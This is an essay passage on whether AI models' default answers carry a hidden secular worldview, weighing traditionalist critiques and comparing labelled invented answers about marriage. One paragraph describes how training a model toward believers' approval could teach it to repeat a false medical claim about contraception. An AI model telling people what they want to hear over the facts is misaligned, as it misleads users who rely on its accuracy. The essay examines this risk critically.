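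*AI comes with a built-in worldview* (2025), a Religion News Service article by an employee of Gloo, describes the outlook behind models' default answers as a "secular, therapeutic and pluralistic framework" whose neutrality often erases theology. It says that models fall back on this framework even when the question is explicitly Christian. If so, the problem also affects answers for which users have requested a religious perspective. Gloo has a commercial interest in this diagnosis, but traditionalists without that interest could make the same complaint.

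Deneen's complaint that liberals turn every bond into a choice suggests a deeper objection. A chatbot that explains Catholic marriage to users who select it, and open marriage to users who select that, presents both as options for someone committed to neither. A Catholic who believes that marriage has a nature regardless of what anyone chooses would find her view stated correctly but contradicted by being offered as an option. Vermeule argues that a supposedly neutral state enforces a morality without admitting it, and the same argument could apply to a supposedly neutral assistant.

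The same thing happens to claims about truth. An atheist can accept the sentence "Christians believe that Christ rose from the dead" without changing his mind about anything, because it is a claim about Christians and not about what happened to a man in Jerusalem. A model asked to speak as a believer will write "Christ rose from the dead", but the user knows that it will write the opposite for the next person. The more convincingly the model speaks as a believer, the more the user may come to see the resurrection as part of a role rather than a claim about what happened.

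Some writers doubt that accurate content would be enough. *About This Issue*, an introductory note in the Catholic magazine The Lamp, starts from Christ's warning about false prophets in Matthew 7 and asks what kind of teacher Claude is. It treats Claude as both a teacher and the fruit of one, because the company that made Claude has a full-time philosopher. *Delete Magisterium AI*, published in New Polity, a Catholic magazine with postliberal sympathies, attacks a chatbot that draws on Church documents. It allows that the content "may be top-notch" but objects that users receive religious instruction through the "irrational act of conversing with a machine". No score on an ideological Turing test could satisfy someone who holds this view.

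This objection succeeds against the claim that passing shows fairness, but it is less clear what a company should do about it. If every default rests on some view of the good, a Christian default would too, and Muslims and atheists could make the same complaint. A traditionalist can reply that his default would be better because it is true, but then he is saying that the secular answer is wrong, which is a different charge from bias. A company can reduce bias by treating traditions alike, but it would have to take a side about God to correct the error he alleges.

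### Why critics of traditionalism might object

Other people worry that models will become too obliging. Adherents judge the test, and they can be mistaken about facts. Suppose a model has to write the Catholic case against contraception, and several judges wrongly believe that the pill makes women permanently infertile. A statement that includes this claim might score higher than one that leaves it out, and training for the judges' acceptance would then teach the model to repeat a medical error. The moral argument doesn't depend on the claim, since it concerns what the sexual act is for.

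The New Republic argues that companies have already sacrificed accuracy to avoid conflict with conservatives. It cites Meta's and Apple's choice of Newsmax as one of many news sources for their AI products. Newsmax is a right-wing broadcaster that paid $67 million and $40 million to settle claims by two voting-machine companies, Dominion and Smartmatic. The article notes that Apple chose Newsmax after the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission had warned Apple about favouring left-wing sources. In July 2026 the commission also proposed treating undisclosed ideological distortion by AI companies as a possible deception of consumers. Apple hasn't explained its choice, so any link to the warning is only a suspicion. But a company that fears being accused of bias has a reason not to correct a popular falsehood.

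Propaganda is a more direct danger, because a forger also needs writing that passes for a believer's. A campaign could send a state legislator five thousand letters about Sunday trading, each in the voice of a different invented churchgoer. There is less of this risk if passing means that believers recognize or endorse a statement, since they can do either knowing that a machine wrote it.

Some readers' own lives are also the subject of the dispute. A gay man who asks about marriage and gets a warm, well-argued case that his own marriage is impossible loses something that a straight reader does not. Presenting that case as one of two reasonable views makes his standing a matter for debate. Many opponents of abortion may have disliked balanced answers for a similar reason.

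### What the usual replies can do

One reply is to separate values from checkable facts. The model states the Catholic case in full except for the claim about infertility, which it corrects if the user brings it up. This fits the order's truth-seeking principle and Cantwell Smith's rule that believers have authority over what they believe but not over external facts. Putting any correction in a note after the statement would keep the statement itself in the believer's voice.

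Separating facts from values works well for claims about pills and less well elsewhere. "Children do best with their married parents" raises a question for researchers but also depends on a judgement about what "best" means. The resurrection is a claim of fact that no survey or experiment will settle. A Thomist who thinks that human beings have a proper end regards that as a truth about the world, so he may see the line between facts and values as part of liberal philosophy. A workable rule would be to correct specific claims where the evidence is strong and leave the rest of the argument as its holders make it.

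A model that argues for a side only on request protects readers who don't want the argument. A gay man who asked a general question wouldn't get an argument against his marriage. But propagandists can also make requests, so companies would need other defences against them, such as watching for bulk use. Arguing only on request also concedes the traditionalist's complaint, since it leaves the model's default answers unchanged.

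Companies could also apply one rule to every tradition. A model that corrects a medical error in a Catholic essay should also correct one in a feminist essay, and a model that writes the case for Sunday closing without a rebuttal should do the same for the secular case against it. Anyone can check this by swapping the sides. However, the rule does not determine which traditions qualify. White supremacists could also judge statements of their view, so a company needs some limit besides whether adherents accept a statement. Some people would put the natural-law view of marriage beyond that limit, which would restart the original dispute, now over where to set the limit.

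### Three answers to one question

If a user asks, "What makes a good marriage?", a company could have its model answer from a tradition the user names, survey several views, or give its own default answer. The answers below are invented.

*Illustration: the user has said that she is Catholic.*

> In a good marriage, you and your husband help each other towards God, welcome children if they come, forgive quickly and pray together. You gave yourselves for life, and the sacrament gives you grace to keep that promise on days when you don't feel like it. If you are ever in danger at home, the Church allows you to live apart.

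*Illustration: a survey.*

> Catholics see marriage as a lifelong sacrament open to children. Muslims generally see it as a solemn contract with duties on both sides. Many secular people see it as a partnership that should last as long as it is good for both partners. Most of them value kindness and loyalty.

*Illustration: the model's default.*

> Good communication and mutual respect matter most. It helps to make time for each other, keep up your own friendships and talk about problems early. If you feel stuck, a couples therapist can help. The right approach depends on what works for both of you.

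| Who is affected | Tradition the user names | Survey | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| A believer | Gets her own reasons | Finds her faith listed as one opinion | Gets useful advice without her reasons for following it |
| Someone undecided | Has no tradition to name | Learns that people disagree, but not much about why | Gets one outlook and may not notice |
| A same-sex couple | Avoid an argument they didn't ask for | May find their marriage listed as a dispute | Get advice that applies to them |
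| The company | Must know many traditions well | Has to defend its choice of views | Faces the charge of a hidden worldview |

Of the three answers, only the Catholic one depends directly on the ability an ideological Turing test measures. Its last sentence shows why accuracy matters. A model that had learned only that Catholics oppose divorce might tell a woman to stay with a violent husband, although Church law lets a spouse in serious danger leave. The drawback is that the believer isn't exposed to other views unless she asks for them.

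The survey suits a student writing an essay and comes close to what Anthropic says it wants from Claude on disputed moral questions, but it is much less helpful to a couple who quarrelled last night. It gives each view one sentence, which is too little for a believer to recognise more than the label. The last view before the summary may also seem like the sensible conclusion.

The default answer would probably help that couple most, whatever they believe, because talking about problems early is good advice for Catholics too. A traditionalist would object to its final sentence, which makes the couple's satisfaction the measure of the marriage with no indication that this view of what marriage is for is contested. A secular reader would lose almost nothing if that sentence were cut.

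A company could combine the policies by giving the practical advice, leaving out the verdict on what marriage is for, and asking whether the user would like an answer from a particular faith or philosophy. The undecided user would then learn that such answers exist. Deneen's followers could still rightly complain that the model was treating faith as a preference.

A Catholic school has an easier choice, because it can name the tradition for all its pupils when it instructs its tutoring program. America.gov can't do that for the whole country, because the First Amendment bars the government from favouring one religion.
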